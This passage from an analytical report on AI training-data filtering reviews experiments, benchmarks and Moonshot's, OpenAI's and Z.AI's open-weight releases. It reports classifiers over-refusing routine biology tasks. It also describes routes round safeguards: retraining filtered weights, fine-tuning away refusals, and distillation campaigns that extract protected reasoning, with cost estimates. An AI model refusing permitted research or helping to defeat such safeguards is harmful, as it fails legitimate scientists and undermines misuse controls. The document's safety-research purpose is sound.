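The team compared several classifiers on documents written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some answering harmless science questions and others answering questions about weapons. Sonnet itself, given written instructions, did best. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents it caught with the share of flagged documents that were harmful, was 0.96 out of 1. Running Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

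The team also added Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier, but the resulting filter slightly raised the model's hazard score. The researchers suspect that real training documents differ from the synthetic ones they used to compare classifiers. If so, a developer can't predict a filter's effect from the classifier's test score and has to train a model to find out.

The headline result was a 33% reduction in harmful capability. At the threshold the team selected, accuracy on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the reduction is a share of the model's lead over guessing:

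(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model's lead was initially small, and two-thirds of it remained. In *Deep Ignorance*, the lead was twice as large, and the weak filter removed about half of it.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of useful ability at that threshold. They tested general academic knowledge, mathematics, and how well the model predicted prose and code. They also separately tested the model on harmless chemistry and biology questions. Stricter filters reduced performance most in those two subjects, as the researchers had expected.

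Wei's later view, that enough filtering would remove much of biology and chemistry, is compatible with this result. Removing a third of a small lead is close to what Wei called a relatively small effect, and stricter filtering did its damage in the subjects he was worried about. The experiment shows that some filtering can lose almost no useful knowledge, but it doesn't show that this holds for a filter strong enough to satisfy Wei.

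### Replacing what the filter removes

O'Brien replied to Wei that a developer can limit the damage by replacing the removed documents with harmless documents about biology. Chen and colleagues also replaced what they removed, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. However, they did not choose extra biology documents as replacements.

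Developers may have a lot of harmless text to replace after filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

The evidence that replacement works is encouraging but inconclusive. O'Brien's team replaced midtraining documents only when using its weak filter, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on MMLU than the one trained with the strong filter. But the weak filter also removed fewer documents, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the replacements.

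The team's test of harmless biology also omits the fields whose researchers are most likely to be affected. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college biology questions, and excluded virology and medical genomics because they overlap too much with WMDP. A good score therefore shows that a filtered model can still help a biology student, but it doesn't measure how much less useful the model has become to a virologist. Extra general biology data can't make up for that loss if the filter removed the papers a virologist needs.

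### How far the loss spreads

Shilov and colleagues measured the loss in neighbouring subjects more directly. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried two filters. The narrow one removed articles classified as biology, and the broad one also removed those classified as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

They expressed the damage as a compute penalty. A penalty of 7% means that an unfiltered model could have predicted the same text equally well with 7% less training compute. A negative penalty means that filtering made the model better at predicting the text.

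| Subject of the text | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% |

People who asked about history would gain slightly from either filter, because more of the model's training was on history. Doctors and chemists would lose a little from the narrow filter and a lot from the broad one. But the broad filter reduced the model's biology performance only slightly more than the narrow one did.

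These models were tiny, and the filters targeted all of biology rather than weapons. Predicting encyclopedia articles is also very different from helping with research. Still, the results suggest that a developer should be cautious about widening a filter to neighbouring subjects, because the extra loss of useful knowledge can be much larger than the extra protection.

### Keeping a full version for approved users

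A host can reduce the loss to specialists by giving approved users a model with the missing knowledge. The simplest way is to train two models separately, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this as prohibitively expensive for frontier models. O'Brien's plan to retrain a copy of a filtered model for registered biologists is cheaper.

Another approach is knowledge localisation, the method mentioned earlier of confining a dangerous subject to removable parameters. Shilov and colleagues do this as follows:

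1. They set aside a few parameters in every layer for biology. In their main Wikipedia experiment, these belonged to one of each layer's 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. On text labelled as biology, the whole model makes the predictions, but the training program updates only the parameters set aside for biology.
3. On text confidently labelled as something else, the program switches those parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
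4. Text without a confident label updates the whole model.
5. After training, the developer sets the biology parameters to zero in the public version and can keep a complete copy for approved users.

Deleting the biology parameters produced a 99% compute penalty on biology, slightly more than either filter did. The penalty was 38% on neighbouring subjects, which was between the results for the two filters, and 5% on general knowledge. The reduced model was about as hard to retrain as a filtered one. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, compared with 85 million for the narrowly filtered model, 92 million for the broadly filtered one, and 13 million for a model that had gone through unlearning.

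Localisation is also less affected by labelling mistakes than filtering is. Once the set-aside parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates them too. The team trained a model on English and Spanish stories, left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabelled, and then tried to remove the model's Spanish by deleting those parameters. Afterwards, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

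However, approved users got a model that was weak in biology. Before deletion, the complete version had an 85% penalty on biology, meaning it had learned little more than an ordinary model would from 15% of the training. Letting biology text update more of the model cut that penalty to 30%, but the public version left after deletion then kept more biology, with a penalty of 88% instead of 99%. The developer has to balance how much biology approved users lose against how much the public version retains.

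Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, seem to have improved on this balance. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. The output of that part of the layer is the sum of whichever modules are switched on:

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here *h_in* is the information entering the layer, *E₁* is the large general module, and *E₂* to *E_N* are the modules for restricted subjects. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, and the general module is always on. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the general parameters only some of the time.

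The team tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialised code. A host could offer 16 combinations of these modules from one training run, so it could give a virology laboratory the virology module without the cybersecurity one. Switching a module off removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and switching it on gave approved users knowledge comparable to that of a model trained normally on the subject.

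GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when the team labelled only half of the training data. The filtered model then contained as much knowledge of the subjects meant to be removed as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. With complete labels, a version of O'Brien's approach did about as well as GRAM. This version added each subject to an already trained filtered model through a small set of extra weights, but its performance fell when several sets were on at once.

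GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but the team tested it against only fairly weak tampering. The attacker had about half a million tokens of training text, whereas the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much. Roland and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text, and they don't know whether turning a model into an assistant would weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

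No such method can help if the dangerous knowledge is too entangled with the useful, which was Wei's original objection. Approval also excludes people such as students and independent researchers, who may have a good reason to ask about virology but find it hard to satisfy a company's checks.

### One version for everyone who downloads it

Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer of open weights could also train with modules and delete the dangerous ones before release. That might give the public a better model than an imprecise filter would, but everyone would still receive the same model.

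Sending the missing module to approved laboratories would be risky. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module has about 49 million parameters, so it would be easy to copy. If one laboratory leaked it, anyone could attach it to the public model without retraining. A host avoids this problem because its approved users never receive the weights.

The developer could instead publish the weights of the filtered model and host the unfiltered one. This would help scientists who are willing to use a hosted service, but not a hospital or company that chose open weights to keep confidential data on its own computers.

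Scientists who need to run the model themselves can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, just as an attacker can. A virology laboratory already has the relevant papers and doesn't have to hide what it is doing. The computing may cost little, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models. But the result may be slightly worse than a model trained on the material from the start. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn less from text added after pretraining than from the same text included in pretraining.

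The harder it is to restore filtered knowledge to a model, the more filtering hinders both attackers and the scientists who need that knowledge. The method that Glarou and Jaggi developed to slow attackers down would also slow down a vaccine researcher.

People who need the knowledge but can't retrain a model, such as a doctor in a small clinic or a biology teacher, probably lose the most. Their loss is smaller if they can use a hosted model for those questions, though that model may refuse to answer.

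### What scientists lose to a host's safeguards

A host that leaves dangerous knowledge in its model has to block dangerous uses, and it also blocks some legitimate research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when models work as agents. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard.

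In one routine task, the agent is asked for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, a request similar to antivenom work. In a fictional task, it is asked to help produce an unnamed protein, and it can discover that the protein is a toxin only by examining the attached sequence. The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, and ran each combination on every task three times.

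The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard, depending on the combination. Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. The companies' external filters caused most of the refusals. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4%.

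Wintermute and colleagues think the filters reacted mainly to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology. A single refusal can also stop an agent partway through a long analysis, so the lost work may be much greater than the blocked request.

These refusal rates are much higher than the 0.05% of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's newer classifiers refused because the specialists deliberately chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary. The rates therefore don't show how often hosted models refuse biology questions in general. Wintermute and colleagues also caution that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so a host could reasonably refuse some of them. Anthropic lifts certain blocks for approved organisations, which should mean fewer refusals for them.

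A second benchmark, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), found an even wider range of refusal rates, from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models given identical prompts in May 2026. It uses 47 protein-design tasks and varies only the target, which is a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins.

The benchmark also suggests that a host could refuse less legitimate work without giving up protection. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing the harmless targets from the risky ones, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than earlier versions and no better at detecting the risky requests.

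Filtering and blocking also inconvenience scientists in different ways. A scientist whose request is blocked knows to look elsewhere, but a filtered model may give a confident wrong answer, as Rathi and Radford's model did about botulism. However, a filtered model can still work with a virology paper that a scientist pastes in, whereas a classifier may block the request because of the paper's contents.

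Companies that host other developers' open-weight models could end up refusing legitimate research while getting less protection, if they rely on classifiers that anyone can download. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of six such classifiers on 40 of the routine tasks and 33 of the concealed threats. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but refused 55% of the legitimate research. Nemotron accepted 88% of the legitimate research but caught only 9% of the threats. The classifiers had to judge each request and its data without any tools, and most were not designed for biology, so a specialised classifier might do much better.

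## What developers of open-weight models have done

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed hacking material from the later training of its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the weights. It also tested a version trained with that material left in. Developers of commercial models rarely publish such comparisons, so this one gives some idea of what filtering achieves outside small research models. OpenAI and Z.AI took different precautions with their own open-weight models.

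### What Moonshot removed

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits the improvement to much more computing in post-training, especially reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a broken program, in a simulated environment and receives a reward when it succeeds.

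Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API from 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face.

As Moonshot increased post-training, its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security-related text in the general midtraining data and to reinforcement learning tasks about security. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept the general coding tasks. Removing the security tasks extends filtering beyond text, since the model then earns no reward for breaking into software.

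Moonshot did not pretrain a new model, however, so K3.1 Pro inherits whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking during pretraining. Park (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* that Moonshot did more than add reinforcement learning to the finished K3, because it also changed the midtraining data. The strongest results in *Deep Ignorance* came from filtering both pretraining and midtraining data. K3.1 Pro is therefore a test of cheaper, partial filtering that a developer can apply to a model it has already pretrained.

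### How much difference the removal made

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploit development, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, with the software's usual defences switched on. For each task, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts. It succeeds if it can make the program run any code it chooses, which is among the most serious things an attacker can do.

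The last column of the table is an inference from the four scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved, if the test has 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

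Without the removal, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. The removal took away 9.5 of those points:

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%

Moonshot therefore prevented about a sixth of the gain, and the released model is still far better at writing exploits than its predecessor.

Even that sixth is uncertain. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the removal made a difference of two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement from 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

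Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a model that solves 90.5% of tasks in three attempts would solve about 54% in one, and a model that solves 81.0% in three would solve about 43% in one. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures are rough. But they also suggest that the removal would do little to hinder a patient attacker, who could match the unfiltered model's score by making a little over four attempts instead of three.

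The most likely reason so much ability survived is that general coding skill carries over to hacking. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashes, and revising approaches that fail, which are the same skills a programmer needs to fix bugs. According to Maier, Moonshot did not set out to train the model to hack, and the model picked up the ability from broad coding data.

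Casper and colleagues had left open whether filtering could work for hacking, and this result is discouraging for narrow filters. Jerry Wei reported a similar result for chemistry and biology at Anthropic, where removing only the text directly about weapons had a small effect. A broader filter might do more, but it would have to remove ordinary programming, which is one of the main uses of these models.

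Filtering the pretraining data as well might still have a larger effect, but the result shows that a developer can't protect against hacking by filtering pretraining data alone. K3 and K3.1 Pro share their pretraining, yet their scores are 48 points apart, so later training either taught the model a great deal about exploits or made it much better at using what it already knew.

### What government testers found in Kimi K3

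The best outside evidence on Moonshot's models concerns the earlier Kimi K3. A joint team from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. The team found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

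The team used two main tests. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives credit for each stage of building an exploit. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

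| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Leading US models | 76% | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of any earlier open-weight model. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The team concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems without human help, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Real networks may be harder, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

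Moonshot was still hosting Kimi K3 when the institutes tested it, so it could in principle have used classifiers to block offensive work. Critics who say that hosted models don't need filtered training data assume that the host uses the protections available to it. Without those protections, a hosted model is almost as exposed as an open-weight one, although the host can still add them later.

The team tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off to measure the models' capabilities. Their scores therefore reflect more than an ordinary customer could obtain, whereas Kimi K3's score is close to what anyone could get by asking.

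Moonshot published K3's weights as planned. Three months later it removed security data from K3.1 Pro's training, a more cautious approach, but the new model was also much more capable. The institutes' findings about K3 therefore don't establish whether K3.1 Pro is safe. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant safety tests after any significant change to a model's training data or post-training methods, which would include the change Moonshot made for K3.1 Pro.

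Moonshot's test also seems easier than ExploitBench. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which require the model to run code of its choosing. On ExploitBench it did not manage this in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% on Moonshot's test therefore does not show that it is more capable than the American models, which scored 76% on ExploitBench. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench would allow a much better comparison.

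### What is known about K3.1 Pro from outside Moonshot

No outside group seems to have published a test of exploit development using K3.1 Pro's released weights, or an attempt to train the missing skills back in. The nearest substitute is the Cyber Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. It measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs software flaws, but not whether the model can build a working exploit.

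While Moonshot was still the only host, K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the index, compared with 41% for Kimi K3 and 57% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). On the part of the index that covers memory errors in 131 open-source projects, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, up from 58%.

These results suggest that K3.1 Pro remains very useful for defence. K3.1 Pro beats DeepSeek's model at defensive work but trails it on Moonshot's exploit test, which is consistent with Moonshot having weakened exploit writing in particular. This evidence is weak, because the gap on the exploit test may be a single task. The results also do not show how much defensive skill K3.1 Pro lost through filtering, because Artificial Analysis did not test the unfiltered version.

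The same results show that the removal is only partly reassuring. K3.1 Pro is now excellent at finding and reproducing flaws, which an attacker must do before exploiting them. A filter aimed only at exploitation still lets an attacker automate much of the work.

How easily someone could restore the rest is unknown. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips before any training began. That puts it beyond a hobbyist's own equipment. But it is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 104 billion. Training cost depends mainly on the parameters in use. If the $50 attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* model rose in proportion, the same amount of text would cost about $750 in computing:

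$50 × 104 / 6.9 ≈ $750

The true cost would probably be higher. Coordinating dozens of chips is inefficient, and learning to write exploits takes repeated practice on long tasks as well as reading. An attacker would also need suitable practice tasks, though many could be built from published software flaws. Many attackers would have no reason to bother, since the released model already solves most of Moonshot's tasks and DeepSeek's solves slightly more. O'Brien warns that filtering alone cannot secure open weights, which is especially relevant here because the released model is missing so little capability.

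### Moonshot's standard for releasing weights

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It does not claim to have made K3.1 Pro incapable of hacking, but says some closed models released at least three months earlier are still more capable.

Moonshot also argues that open models help defence, because more organisations can use them to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A hospital that cannot send its code to an outside company could run an open-weight model on its own machines. Moonshot adds that advanced capabilities should spread gradually. A delay behind the frontier does give defenders some time to find and fix flaws first.

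Moonshot's rule assesses marginal risk by comparing open-weight models with leading hosted models, which is the wrong comparison. A leading hosted model may be better at writing exploits, but its developer can block misuse, so a somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors could be more useful to a criminal. This is why Tse and colleagues want stricter thresholds for open-weight models, whereas Moonshot's rule would let these models become more capable as long as they stayed slightly behind the best hosted ones.

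Comparing K3.1 Pro with other open-weight models is more informative and more favorable to Moonshot. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was already available and scored higher on the exploit test than the filtered K3.1 Pro. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek's model. By Moonshot's own measurements, then, filtering kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the strongest of these open models at writing exploits. The benefit is real but narrow, since each model's score may differ from the next by only one task, and it lasts only until another developer publishes a stronger model.

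Three months is also a short time for the defenders Moonshot has in mind. Organisations running neglected software are probably among the slowest to install patches, so the systems that could gain most from an open model may also be the most exposed to attacks that use it.

Moonshot made these choices under outside pressure. Baptista reports that a week earlier China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering flaws. If governments adopt such rules, developers may have to show that a removal worked, and a small in-house test would be weak evidence.

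### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI had faced a similar decision in August 2025, when it published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It filtered their pretraining data, which Moonshot did not do for K3.1 Pro, but the filtering targeted CBRN weapons, and dangerous biology in particular. According to the model card, OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. This confirms the hints about GPT-4o that Stella Biderman had pointed to, and means OpenAI had considered filtering worthwhile for a hosted model too.

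OpenAI did not rely on the filter to justify releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers also tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as Eric Wallace and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are contests in breaking into practice systems.

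After this training, gpt-oss still performed worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both subjects. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance on them. OpenAI counted these results in favour of publishing the weights.

Unlike most filtering experiments, the biology test combined retraining with web access. But it measured the whole model, so it does not show how much the filter contributed. Gpt-oss may have stayed below the threshold mainly because it was less capable than o3. Casper and colleagues cite its filter as ineffective.

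Moonshot compared filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, but only before any attack. OpenAI measured what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights, without measuring what the filter had changed. A developer could learn whether its filter was worthwhile by retraining the filtered and unfiltered versions of its model on hazardous material and comparing them afterwards. If they were then equally dangerous, the filter would have added little protection against a capable attacker, regardless of how the two versions scored at release.

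Tse and colleagues now consider worst-case testing like OpenAI's necessary before an open release. They want it to cover more than fine-tuning, since people can also edit a model's weights directly, merge it with other models or manipulate its activations. But even a thorough test can become outdated. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against the training methods and tools of mid-2025, but people can still download the same weights and combine them with whatever has appeared since.

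### Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights only once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. This description comes from Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI helped write, so it is partly the company's account of its own conduct.

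A staged release gives the developer time to retrain the model or withhold the weights if the partners find a problem. It also lets defenders use the model first, so they can find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers have an unrestricted copy. It doesn't change what the model knows, and once the weights are released, they are as easy to alter as any others.

Moonshot also hosted its models before releasing the weights, but only briefly, and it announced a deadline for the weights in advance. K3.1 Pro was hosted for less than two weeks. That gave Artificial Analysis enough time to run its benchmarks, but it left little time to attempt serious retraining attacks on a model of that size, and outsiders cannot freely attempt them through an API. The British and American institutes published their finding about Kimi K3's safeguards four days before the weights were due. They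 had run only some of their usual tests, partly because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

Z.AI's approach gives evaluators more influence because the company publishes a model only after they finish their work. But to test a filter properly, at least some evaluators would need the weights before release, so that they could attack the model as a future user might. They would also need enough computing power to retrain it, and few organisations outside the large companies have enough for models like K3.1 Pro.

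## How knowledge passes from hosted models into open weights

The case against filtering a hosted model's training data assumes that the model stays on its developer's servers and that its knowledge stays behind the developer's safeguards. Neither is guaranteed. Someone could steal the weights, train another model on the hosted model's answers, or alter the model through the developer's fine-tuning service. The developer could also publish the weights. Even if none of this happens, another company may soon release an equally capable open-weight model.

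### Theft of the weights

A thief who copied a hosted model's weights could run the model without its deployment safeguards. Jerry Wei concedes that filtering would help in that case.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The best-known accusation of 2026, covered in Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, was that Moonshot had trained on the outputs of an Anthropic model, not that it had taken the weights. The lack of public cases is only modestly reassuring, since a company might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it.

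Filtering would probably help less than Wei's concession suggests. States and other well-resourced groups are likely to be the most able to steal a leading model's weights, and they could also afford to retrain a filtered model. The filter would matter more if the thief leaked the weights to people with less skill. It would not help at all if the host also kept an unfiltered version for approved biologists and the thief took that one.

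### The distillation allegations

Developers often distil their own models, training one on another's answers. The US government objects to companies doing this on a huge scale with a competitor's model, against that competitor's terms of use.

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in this way. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 about a week earlier. Chow reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to train K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made this possible. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that some researchers stressed the lack of evidence and others pointed to the model's technical innovations.

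The day before the accusation, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new architecture, according to 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Another employee, Randy Xia, replied directly to Kratsios that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The Chinese government also rejected the claim, insisting that the country's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

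Xia's reply is a strong argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that Moonshot added some of those answers late in post-training, or used earlier American models. The two release dates also can't disprove Kratsios's allegation that Moonshot ran an internal platform for distilling US models. But 李 reports that even Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI and publicly attacked K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

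The accusations grew in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. In their summary, they name R1 and V3 as models that DeepSeek trained this way, but accuse Moonshot only in general terms.

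On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that began in early July and that people associated with Moonshot were behind parts of it. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for that link.

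OpenAI and the US government both have an interest in making these accusations, but several Chinese developers have probably distilled American models on a considerable scale. It is much less certain how much this contributed to any particular open-weight model, and there is little public evidence about K3.

### What a distilled model learns

Distillation passes on only what appears in the stronger model's outputs. A host can therefore keep hazardous knowledge out of models trained on those outputs by filtering it from its own model's training data, or by using classifiers to block answers that contain it. If the classifiers work well, they also give some protection against hazardous knowledge in the open-weight models that other companies train on the hosted model's outputs.

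The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that this may have happened with Kimi K3, which did well on general tests but fell far behind American models at writing exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few good examples of advanced hacking. A model trained on those answers could learn to program well without learning much about exploits.

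This hypothesis is reasonable, but there are simpler explanations. Chinese models had trailed American ones in cyber capability since at least early 2025, and K3's results fit that trend whether or not Moonshot distilled anything. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at writing exploits, mainly because of Moonshot's own additional training. So even if blocking answers about hacking slowed an imitator down, it can't stop a company from developing the skill in other ways.

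Filtering has an advantage over some deployment safeguards here. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to obtain protected reasoning, the internal record a model keeps while working through a task. This record can contain information that the model leaves out of its final answer. A safeguard that checks only final answers would miss that information, but a filtered model would have less of it to write down.

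Distillation also creates a problem for developers who filter their own open-weight models. A developer could carefully filter its web text and then restore some of the missing knowledge by training on answers from an unfiltered hosted model, so the filter has to cover those answers too. A few billion tokens of answers is tiny compared with the text used to pretrain a large model. Huang spoke of training on 20 trillion tokens, of which 2 billion would be 0.01%. But that is still more than the roughly 305 million tokens used in the longest retraining attack in *Deep Ignorance*.

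### Fine-tuning by customers

Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Researchers have removed a hosted model's refusals this way, and Tse and colleagues cite such services as a reason not to contrast hosted and open-weight models too sharply. But the altered model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can still monitor its use and delete it.

Filtering would be useful here. A small amount of training can undo refusals, but in *Deep Ignorance*, training on unrelated text restored none of the filtered knowledge. A customer who wanted that knowledge back would have to submit documents about the hazardous subject, which the host is more likely to recognise. The protection is weaker if the customer's legitimate work is close to the filtered subject, as when Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered protein models on non-viral proteins.

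A host that hasn't filtered its training data still has its classifiers, which customers don't alter when they fine-tune a model. However, the first check in Anthropic's newer system reads the model's activations, which fine-tuning can change, so a host using that design would have to confirm that the check still works on each customised model. A host can also refuse to offer fine-tuning on its most capable models. Customer fine-tuning is therefore a fairly weak reason to filter a hosted model's training data, at least for a company that supervises the service closely.

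### Hosted models that become open-weight models

Some developers host a model first and publish its weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI. Z.AI also hosted GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Other companies keep their best models closed. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, and OpenAI released gpt-oss as a separate model instead of publishing o3's weights. Whether a hosted model later becomes open therefore depends mostly on who made it, and for Moonshot's recent models an open release was close to certain from the start.

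A developer has to filter the training data before it knows whether it will release the weights. If it trains an unfiltered model because it expects to keep it hosted, and later decides to release it, it can't remove the hazardous knowledge cleanly. It would have to retrain the model from scratch, redo only the later stages as Moonshot did, or use unlearning, which further training tends to reverse. Filtering early keeps the option of a safer open release, but the model loses some useful knowledge even if the developer never publishes the weights.

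Waiting can also make an open release less risky, because by the time a company publishes an old hosted model, people may already be able to download several more capable ones. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a model again when they change how they release it. Otherwise, a developer might publish a model based on an assessment that assumed classifiers would be running.

Both theft and later publication weaken the case for relying on deployment safeguards alone, but they strengthen the case for filtering less than one might expect. In the earlier hosted example, which used invented numbers, a filtered model still provided the help 60% of the time, so filtering reduced the chance of misuse from 5% to 3%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker gets the weights, and that someone with the weights can get the help from a filtered model 90% of the time by retraining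 it:

Without the filter: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

With the filter: 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 90% = 11.7%

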